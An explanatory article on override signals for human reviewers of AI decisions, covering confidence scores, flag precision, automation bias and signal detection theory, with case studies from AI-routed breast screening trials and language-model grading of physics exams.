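# Signals that prompt human reviewers to override AI decisions

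## What an override signal is and when one helps

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide or recommend who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look and which applicant goes forward. These systems make mistakes, and a common safeguard is a person who can correct them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls this human oversight, meaning that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

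A reviewer is the person who can accept, change, reject or stop an AI system's output. Regulators and researchers also call this person an "operator" or "overseer". An override is the reviewer's decision to replace, reject or halt what the system decided or recommended. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

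The power to override an AI decision is of little use unless the reviewer has a reason to use it on one case and not another. A loan officer with hundreds of files cannot rework each one from scratch. An override signal is anything a system shows or does to alert a reviewer that a particular output may need an override. Whether it helps depends on how well it picks out the wrong outputs and what the reviewer does with it.

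### Approval and supervision

Reviewers work under two different arrangements. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, a "human in the loop" takes part in every decision cycle, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and intervenes only as needed. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, makes the same distinction between approving an AI's output and monitoring its decisions with the option to intervene. For example, a bank that requires approval sends a refusal letter only after a loan officer confirms it. Under monitoring, the letters go out automatically, but the officer can pull one back or stop the whole run.

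An approving reviewer opens every file, so a signal only helps her decide where to focus. A supervising reviewer may have no reason to open a file except the signal, and it has to reach her in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that the time between a warning cue and the failure limits what anyone can do.

The EDPS argues that when a person approves an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

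### Four signals on one refused loan

Suppose an AI system refuses an application for a loan, and a loan officer has the power to overturn the refusal.

A confidence score is the AI system's estimate, given as a number or grade, of how likely its output is to be correct. The officer would see "refuse, 62%", and the bank could send every refusal below a set threshold, say 80%, to a person.

A divergence signal is a flag raised when two judgements of the same case differ, or when a system departs from its usual behaviour. Here it might appear because a second model, or a colleague who read the file without seeing the AI's answer, would have granted the loan.

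A structured rationale is a set of reasons in a fixed form, in which the AI explains its output or the reviewer explains a decision about that output. For example, a loan refusal might come with fields for income, debts and missed payments, and a loan officer could catch the mistake by noticing that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name.

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a system when some measure crosses a limit and keeps it halted until a set condition is met. The bank's circuit breaker might stop all automatic refusals once they reach twice the usual daily number, and let them resume only after a manager approves. The term also refers to an unrelated technique for training language models to break off harmful answers.

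The breaker acts before anyone has looked at anything. With the other signals the refusal stands unless the officer does something about it.

The EDPS asks for confidence scores, a clear rationale, and guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions under conditions it is not equipped to handle. Gaube and colleagues also list valid confidence estimates among the cues that reviewers need, along with gaps between an output and a valid outside benchmark, and departures from the expected spread of outputs. A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right.

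Even a good score has no effect by itself. The EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty about a case and proceed anyway, because nobody built in a step to refer the case to a person.

### Misses, false alarms and flag precision

A signal can fail by not flagging a wrong output (a miss) or by flagging a correct one (a false alarm). Flag precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, so reviewers can use it to judge how much weight to give a flag.

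In an invented example, an AI system makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A signal flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, which gives 160 correct flags, 40 misses and 980 false alarms. The reviewer receives 1,140 flags and spends time on about six out of seven of them without finding an error, so the flag precision is 14%.

This signal's precision is low because errors are rare, not because the signal is bad. It flags four fifths of the 200 wrong decisions, which is 160, and a tenth of the 9,800 right ones, which is 980. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same signal would raise 1,600 correct flags and 800 false alarms, for a precision of 67%. As the AI gets better, a smaller share of the flags will be correct unless the signal also improves.

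### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Reviewers err in two directions as well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That agreement rate is weak evidence of automation bias unless we also know how often the system was wrong, because officers should agree 95% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time.

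The opposite failure is rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, and treats good use of an AI as the ability to avoid both. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, also finds no uniform reaction in the research, with some people tending to accept what an algorithm proposes and others tending to refuse it.

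In one experiment, the same group of people often overrode correct advice and accepted wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. Overrides of correct advice made up 20.8% of all trials, and overrides of wrong advice made up 9.7%. About a third of the overrides were therefore justified, compared with the quarter expected from overriding at random. Participants also accepted roughly 61% of the wrong advice. They were ordinary car buyers. The study excluded dealers and appraisers, who might do better.

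In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, rejecting correct help was again the more common error, though both error rates were far lower. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

A thought experiment from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps explain why correct advice gets rejected. An AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the doctor who checks it diagnoses 80% correctly. The doctor needs a way to tell which of the AI's diagnoses to reject. In the simplest case, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors, the doctor and the AI disagree on 26 of every 100 patients. The doctor is right in 8 of those cases and the AI in 18. Her disagreement is a useful flag because it catches 8 of the AI's 10 errors, but overriding the AI every time she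 disagrees would do more harm than good.

The AI Act mentions only one of the two failures: Article 14 calls for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this may give developers a reason to design systems that push reviewers to correct too much. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have chosen this deliberately, tolerating human error so long as decision-making power does not shift to machines. That choice is defensible, although the extra errors harm people.

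### Ability and readiness

A reviewer who overrides AI decisions more often will catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions, even if she has become no better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates how well a person can detect errors (sensitivity) from how readily the person reports one given the same evidence (response bias). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to reviewers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

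The calculation needs two rates. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides and F the share of right outputs that she overrides too. The function Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however high that rate is. A higher c means she wants more evidence before she overrides.

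The used-car experiment shows why the separation matters. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants only the AI's verdict, and others the verdict plus separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The second group made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, mostly because they agreed with the AI more often and it was right three times out of four. A calculation from the published rates puts d′ at about 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, a small change, while c rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The second group also overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.4% of such cases against 43.8%.

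Participants in this experiment did not react when the two assessments visibly conflicted. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed, so a conflict carried no information about whether the AI was right, and participants could not have gained by acting on it. The result therefore does not prove that people ignore conflicts in general. The experiment does show that visible agreement persuades people even when it is not evidence that the AI is right.

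Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in a different task. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some alone and some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The type of help made no overall difference to sensitivity or accuracy. But all three designs that included a recommendation led people to call a theme present on less evidence, while a design that let them explore the evidence without a recommendation did not. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. Participants were judging whether a theme was present, not whether the AI was wrong, so the result applies to reviewers only indirectly.

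Unfair decisions may be even harder to detect. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals (1,411 people in Italy and Germany, according to a European Commission summary) made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair.

A flag should change how much evidence a reviewer needs before overriding a decision, and the theory gives a rule for the size of that change. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy for a person working with an alert is to use two thresholds, a lower one for cases with an alert and a higher one for cases without. In the invented loan example, there are about 6 right decisions for every wrong one among the flagged cases, and about 220 for every wrong one among the rest. If overturning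 a right decision is as bad as missing a wrong one, the reviewer should override a flagged decision when the evidence in the file is at least 6 times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. For an unflagged decision, it should be at least 220 times as likely. Both thresholds would change if one error were worse than the other.

### What the reviewer adds

In the same invented example, a person reviews the 1,140 flagged decisions. She corrects 70% of the flagged errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the flagged decisions that were right, so she fixes 112 errors and makes about 29 new ones. People tire when most warnings prove unnecessary. If she tires and corrects only 30% of the flagged errors, while still wrongly overriding 3% of the right decisions, she fixes 48 errors and makes about 29 new ones.

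| Invented example: 10,000 decisions, 200 wrong | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Alert reviewer, flagged cases only | 112 | 29 | 117 |
| Tired reviewer, flagged cases only | 48 | 29 | 181 |
| Alert reviewer, all 10,000 cases | 140 | 294 | 354 |

The signal is the same in the second and third rows, but most of its benefit is gone in the third. The tired reviewer is more reluctant to override and also worse at telling errors from correct decisions, with her d′ falling from 2.4 to 1.4. If she had only become more reluctant, the spoiled decisions would have dropped from 29 to about 2. She has to fix about 30 of the 160 flagged errors just to make up for the 29 decisions she spoils.

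The last row shows the result if the alert reviewer keeps the same two rates on every file. She catches more errors than before, but she also overturns 3% of the 9,800 right decisions, which is more than the total number of errors, so the bank ends up worse off than with no reviewer. A signal helps by keeping a fallible reviewer away from 8,860 decisions that contain almost no errors for her to correct and many right decisions she could overturn.

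All of this assumes that the reviewer can act. Gaube and colleagues require that the right information be available and that the reviewer notice it and read it correctly. They also require that she have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that intervening be feasible at that moment. Poland's public employment offices did not fully meet this second set of conditions. According to the EDPS, they used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the result. But the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers, afraid of scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited overrides.

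## Breast screening in Sweden: risk scores that decide how many radiologists read

Like Poland's employment offices, breast screening has too many cases for the people who check them. Almost all of the mammograms (breast X-rays) are normal. European guidelines still recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, because a single reader misses more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

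The radiologists either clear a woman or recall her for further tests. If they are unsure, they can take the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. A recall that leads to no cancer diagnosis is a false positive. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Researchers who re-examined the earlier mammograms found highly suspicious signs for about 20–30% of interval cancers, so a better reading could have caught some of them.

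### From a score to one reader or two

Lång and colleagues set up the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden to test whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Each woman was assigned after her images were taken, so neither she nor the radiographer knew her group. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to choose it.

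In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two, the second of whom could see the first one's assessment. If the system could not process an examination, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

The radiologists saw the score as they read. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image, which the radiologists read first without the marks and then with them. The system added an extra flag to the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

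An early safety analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how the cancers were spread across the scores in the AI group:

| Score in the AI group | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Extra flag (part of score 10) | 2 | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

About 7% of the examinations had a score of 10, and they contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists read about 5,000 for each cancer found.

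The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women who had the extra flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, despite an instruction that favoured recall.

### Risk and confidence

The risk score is closer to a rank than to a probability of cancer. The developer set the scale so that each number would cover about a tenth of examinations, and a 10 places a mammogram among the most suspicious. Only about 7% of the women with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found.

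A confidence score would differ. Let p be the probability of cancer. The output "normal" is right with probability 1 − p and "cancer" with probability p, so confidence in the more likely answer is the larger of the two. It is lowest when p is 50% and high when p is near 0% or 100%. For an average woman with a score of 10, p is about 7%, so a calibrated system would report "normal" with about 93% confidence.

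Using confidence instead of risk would have changed who got a second reader. Under the invented bank's rule, the hospital would have sent every output with less than 80% confidence for extra review. If each woman's risk equalled her group's average, only the 490 examinations with the extra flag would have qualified, at about 72% confidence. The radiologists found 72 cancers among the other 2,385 examinations with a score of 10, which would have gone to only one reader under this rule.

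Routing by risk makes sense because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary reading. A programme that counts a missed cancer as 100 times worse should add a reader whenever the extra reading has more than about a 1% chance of catching a cancer, even though most of the women whose mammograms get that reading will be healthy.

Some systems do route mammograms by the AI's confidence. Health Imaging describes one from the company Vara that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when the AI's confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding.

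Either kind of score becomes a routing rule once someone picks a threshold, which determines both the workload and the number of missed cancers. Finding the last few cancers can take many additional checks. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, an AI system sent 1,345 cases for an additional human check, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers. The researchers then simulated a stricter threshold, which would have sent 896 cases and caught 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser threshold therefore required 449 more checks to find one more cancer.

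### Interval cancers, detection and workload

MASAI mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase when most mammograms had only one reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

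| MASAI, final results | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 1.2 times the other group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.2.

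The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the 12% difference as non-significant. This is a better reading than that of a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), who treats the difference as a clinically relevant improvement.

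The evidence is firmer that screening found more cancers in the AI group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives full-trial detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09–1.51), with 44.2% less reading work in the AI group.

However, finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers do not fall. By a rough count from the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have become interval cancers during the follow-up. Radiologists might have found some of them at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm.

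The early analysis gave some reason to worry about harmless cancers. The AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 38 in the other group. But in the final results, sensitivity was higher in the AI group for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones, so harmless cancers are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### How much of the result is due to routing

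In MASAI, most examinations in the AI group had fewer readers than those in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group also saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, and had instructions to recall most women with the highest risk. The trial tested these changes together against double reading, so it cannot show the effect of routing alone.

The saving in work can still be traced to routing. In the early analysis, the AI group saved 36,886 readings, nearly all of them because 36,815 examinations had one reader instead of the standard two.

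The change in the number of readers probably doesn't explain the additional cancers found in the AI group. No examination in that group had more routine readers than it would have had in the standard group, because even those with a score of 10 got the usual two. Sending fewer images to a second reader cannot by itself reveal a cancer that two readers would have missed. It might help indirectly if radiologists with half the work pay closer attention to each image, but the AI's marks and scores are a more direct explanation.

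AI-STREAM, a Korean study summarised in the same systematic review, examined AI support without routing. In Korea's single-reading system, the detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it, a 13.8% increase. Routing cannot explain that gain because the AI did not change the number of readers. But the study was not a randomised trial and took place in a different population, so its 13.8% cannot simply be subtracted from MASAI's 29%.

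The visible scores may also have changed the radiologists' decisions. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use this effect. They reasoned that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew cancer was rare among women with low scores, and would miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common among women with high scores. In signal detection theory, this amounts to using two thresholds, with less evidence needed to recall a flagged case. The recall rates are consistent with this, since the radiologists recalled 1.2% of women with scores of 1 to 9 and 14.5% of those with a score of 10. But the second group had far more cancers, so the rates would have differed greatly even if the radiologists had never seen a score.

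A visible score can also mislead radiologists. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. That only addresses whether radiologists trust high scores too much. Trusting a low score too much leads to a missed cancer, which may appear later as an interval cancer. The final figures are somewhat reassuring, since interval cancers in the AI group as a whole stayed within the margin. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI over time.

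These results all come from one reading centre with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get different results from the same routing rule.

### Leaving the lowest scores unread

A programme might consider leaving low-scoring mammograms unread if a radiologist must read 5,000 of them to find one cancer. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied two methods to every woman's images. In the first, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the second, the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists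 read the rest with AI support.

The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also found more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6–24.4). But recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0–20.6), so the method failed the non-inferiority test for recall. According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, recalls rose from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, and the test's margin was 5%.

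The AI method found 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either method, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. Whether the extra recalls are worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs earlier diagnosis against the anxiety and cost of unnecessary tests. Detection and recall both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered, three-dimensional picture of the breast.

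The Córdoba method used the same version of Transpara as MASAI and left examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread. OncoDaily reports that there were 19,917 of these examinations. The standard readers found 11 cancers among them, most of them subtle, including 9 in tomosynthesis images.

If the programme had used the AI method alone, nobody could have overridden the AI on those 11 cancers, because no radiologist would have seen the images. Even a tired or overly trusting radiologist has some chance of noticing a cancer in a low-scoring image. The researchers know about these misses only because other radiologists read every image in parallel. In routine use, the cancers would have gone undetected until the women had symptoms or came to a later screening.

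The 11 misses were among 24 cancers that standard reading found and the AI method missed. The AI method found 54 that standard reading missed, so a programme using it could find more cancers in total while missing some that two radiologists would have caught.

The trial could not measure interval cancers because every woman was screened with both methods. The evidence for leaving images unread is therefore weaker than MASAI's evidence for having one radiologist read them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for further study of the legal and safety questions.

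### A threshold that needed resetting in London

The same threshold can select different shares of cases in different screening programmes. Transpara's scale was meant to give about 30% of examinations a score of 8 to 10, but the share was 23% in the Swedish trial and 36% in Córdoba. The two programmes screened women of different ages, and Córdoba used tomosynthesis for many of them, although its share was also high among ordinary mammograms. A hospital that copied the Córdoba rule could see a much larger or smaller reduction in work than Córdoba did.

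The same thing can happen within one programme over time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google system in England's National Health Service (NHS). They first tested it on 115,973 past examinations, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer at the time or were diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human reader identified 43.7%. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting its results affect care.

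This system's AI recommends a recall when the score is above a threshold, which the researchers set using the older images. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's, but after about two weeks they found it was far above that limit.

| AI recall rate in London (first human reader in brackets) | Original threshold | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
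| Service 1 | 11.3% (3.8%) | 6.7% (4.7%) |
| Service 2 | 12.3% (5.3%) | 10% (4.7%) |

The reset brought the first service to the target. The second was still more than five points above its human readers.

The AI distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones as well as before, but too many of its scores were above the threshold. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer above one without, was 0.98 in both the old and new data when the researchers used comparable definitions.

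Small changes in the images can cause this. Suppose a new machine produces images with slightly more contrast, and the AI gives all of them slightly higher scores. The women with cancer still have the highest scores, but some healthy women who would have scored just below the threshold now score just above it. Screening includes so many healthy women that even a small shift in scores adds many recalls.

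In the older data, for example, the AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. If the scores followed a normal curve, an upward shift of only 0.3 standard deviations would produce that difference. Kelly and colleagues name the newer machine as one likely cause of the problem in London. They also point to a different mix of cases and to human readers who had become less likely to recall healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

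If the system had been in use as a second reader, the excess recalls would have created more work for human readers. NHS services send disagreements between readers to arbitration, where further readers settle the case, and each arbitration takes about as long as five ordinary readings. Even with a suitable threshold, the arbitration workload can grow. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, a companion study, the AI halved the number of human screen readings at two centres but raised arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall.

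The researchers used the recall rate to monitor the system because they could not wait years for interval cancers to appear. The measure is quick but ambiguous, since recalls also rise when more women happen to have cancer. Only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer found at screening, and the rates varied widely from week to week.

A new machine that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because fewer cancers would reach the threshold and the only early sign would be a fall in recalls, which a busy department might welcome. The Swedish researchers guarded against this by checking that the overall recall rate stayed at or above its pre-trial level of about 2.1%.

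## Exam grading by a language model: confidence flags that send answers to an examiner

Mammography systems give every image a score as part of their normal output. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text, so users need a separate confidence score to know how likely an answer is to be right. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could grade physics exam papers. They then compared the model's marks with the official ones, which shows how well its confidence predicted its accuracy.

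### Grading 10,364 pages twice

The exam papers came from a national theory exam in the Indian Physics Olympiad (350 students), the camp that selects India's team for the international competition (26 students) and a university exam in quantum mechanics (40 students). The students already had their results, so the AI's marks affected nobody. The researchers erased the examiners' marks and comments from the scans, then gave GPT-5.5 the questions, the solutions and the examiners' rubrics, which set out what earns full or partial credit and how to treat an early mistake that carries into later steps.

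GPT-5.5 graded everything twice. After the first round, the researchers studied the disagreements with the official marks and rewrote the instructions so that the model would work page by page and identify the evidence for each mark. The output for each question part now included a confidence label and, where needed, a flag for human review. The model did not see the official marks or its own earlier ones.

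The model's total scores in the second round correlated with the official totals at 0.93 to 0.96. In both rounds, its top five students at the selection camp were the five with the highest official scores. Its marks on individual question parts were less reliable. Across 7,058 parts, its second-round marks matched the official ones exactly in 70% and differed by more than one point in 7%.

Some of those differences may be the examiners' mistakes. One examiner graded each question and another checked it, but partial credit is hard for people too. Pathak and colleagues cite a study in which four instructors scored 20 physics answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement on the middling answers was 0.28 with a general rubric and 0.89 with a checklist.

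### What the flags caught and missed

In every exam, the average gap between the AI's mark and the official mark was much smaller for answers where the model's confidence label was high.

| Average gap, as a share of the marks available | High confidence | Medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National olympiad exam | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Selection camp, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| Selection camp, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
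| University exam | 9.8% | 28.2% |

For the selection camp, Pathak and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if examiners had relied on the flags. Of 1,898 question parts, 1,724 had high confidence and no review flag. Accepting the model's marks for these parts would have left examiners with 174 to read, but 87 of those marks (5%) were more than one point from the official mark.

The published error rates allow an estimate of how many large differences the flags caught. About 6% of the theory parts and 14% of the experimental parts were off by more than one point, about 147 parts in total. Rounding could change that total by about ten either way.

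| Selection camp | Question parts | Off by more than one point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an examiner | 174 | about 60 | about 34% |
| Accepted without review | 1,724 | 87 | 5% |
| All | 1,898 | about 147 | about 8% |

The flags worked well for prioritizing review. A part sent to an examiner was about seven times as likely as an accepted one to have a large difference, so an examiner with limited time should start with the flagged parts. About a third of the flagged parts had a large difference, more than double the 14% precision in the invented loan example.

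The flags were a much weaker reason to skip reviewing the unflagged parts. More than half of the large differences were in those parts, which no examiner would have checked. Even if examiners had corrected every flagged part perfectly, the share of parts with a large difference would have fallen only from about 8% to just under 5%, leaving more than three such parts per student on average.

Those errors did not change who made the Indian team, because each student's total combined marks from 73 question parts. They could matter more near a cut-off. In the national exam, which sends about 35 to 40 students to the camp, the AI's top 40 included only 31 of the official top 40. A confidence flag does not reflect whether a single mark decides a student's place.

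Pathak and colleagues conclude that examiners should use the flags to decide what to inspect first, but should still check the other marks before accepting them. This is closer to MASAI, where one radiologist still read low-scoring mammograms, than to a system that leaves cases unread.

A stricter confidence threshold brings the AI's marks closer to human ones but leaves examiners more answers to grade. An earlier study of physics grading, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024), varied the thresholds. When the AI handled half of the grading, the fit between its marks and the human ones (R², which has a maximum of 1) was about 0.91. When it handled only a fifth, the fit rose to about 0.96.

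### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing which answers to review, because calibration only concerns averages. That choice also requires discrimination, the ability to rank wrong answers below right ones. AUC, also used for the London screening system, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

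Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three different methods score them.

| Ten invented answers | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | all 60% | all 60% | yes | 0.50 |
| Method B | all 99% | all 95% | no | 1.00 |
| Method C | four at 80%, two at 40% | one at 80%, three at 40% | yes | 0.71 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check first. Method B overstates the model's accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, yet flagging answers below 97% confidence would send exactly the four wrong ones to a reviewer. The right threshold is hard to know, however, and one of 80% would send no answers.

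Method C is more like a real system. Reviewing the five answers with 40% confidence catches three of the four errors, and the other two reviews are unnecessary. The review misses the fourth error because it has 80% confidence, the same as four right answers.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that AUC for language models usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A person reviewing everything it withheld would have to read about 60 of every 100 answers. At an AUC of 0.85, the model still had to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

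### Three ways to get a confidence score

A confidence score can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If they are 0.45, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02, the total is 0.60 and the confidence in A is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%. For an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence score.

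Users cannot access these probabilities in many commercial models. The probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons at length before answering, because the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning and the final token captures little of it.

Alternatively, any model can be asked to state its confidence, as a percentage or with labels like those GPT-5.5 produced, but it is less clear what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference in AUC of 0.16. A high rating therefore partly reflects the model's tendency to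 stick with an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

In the four models that did not reason at length, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68). In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. It is therefore reasonable to ask a model like GPT-5.5 how confident it is, though Kumaran did not test that model.

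A third method is to have the model grade the same answer several times and count how often the marks agree. If eight out of ten attempts give the same mark, the confidence in that mark is 80%. This takes more computation, and it gives a wrong mark high confidence when the model repeats the same mistake.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics and compared the results with labels from human coders. Across five identical runs, the label changed on only 65 questions, although about 30% of the labels in an earlier run had differed from the human ones. Even if all 65 were wrong, disagreement between runs would have flagged less than a fifth of the errors. Yorke used a setting that keeps random variation low, so a different setting might have flagged more errors.

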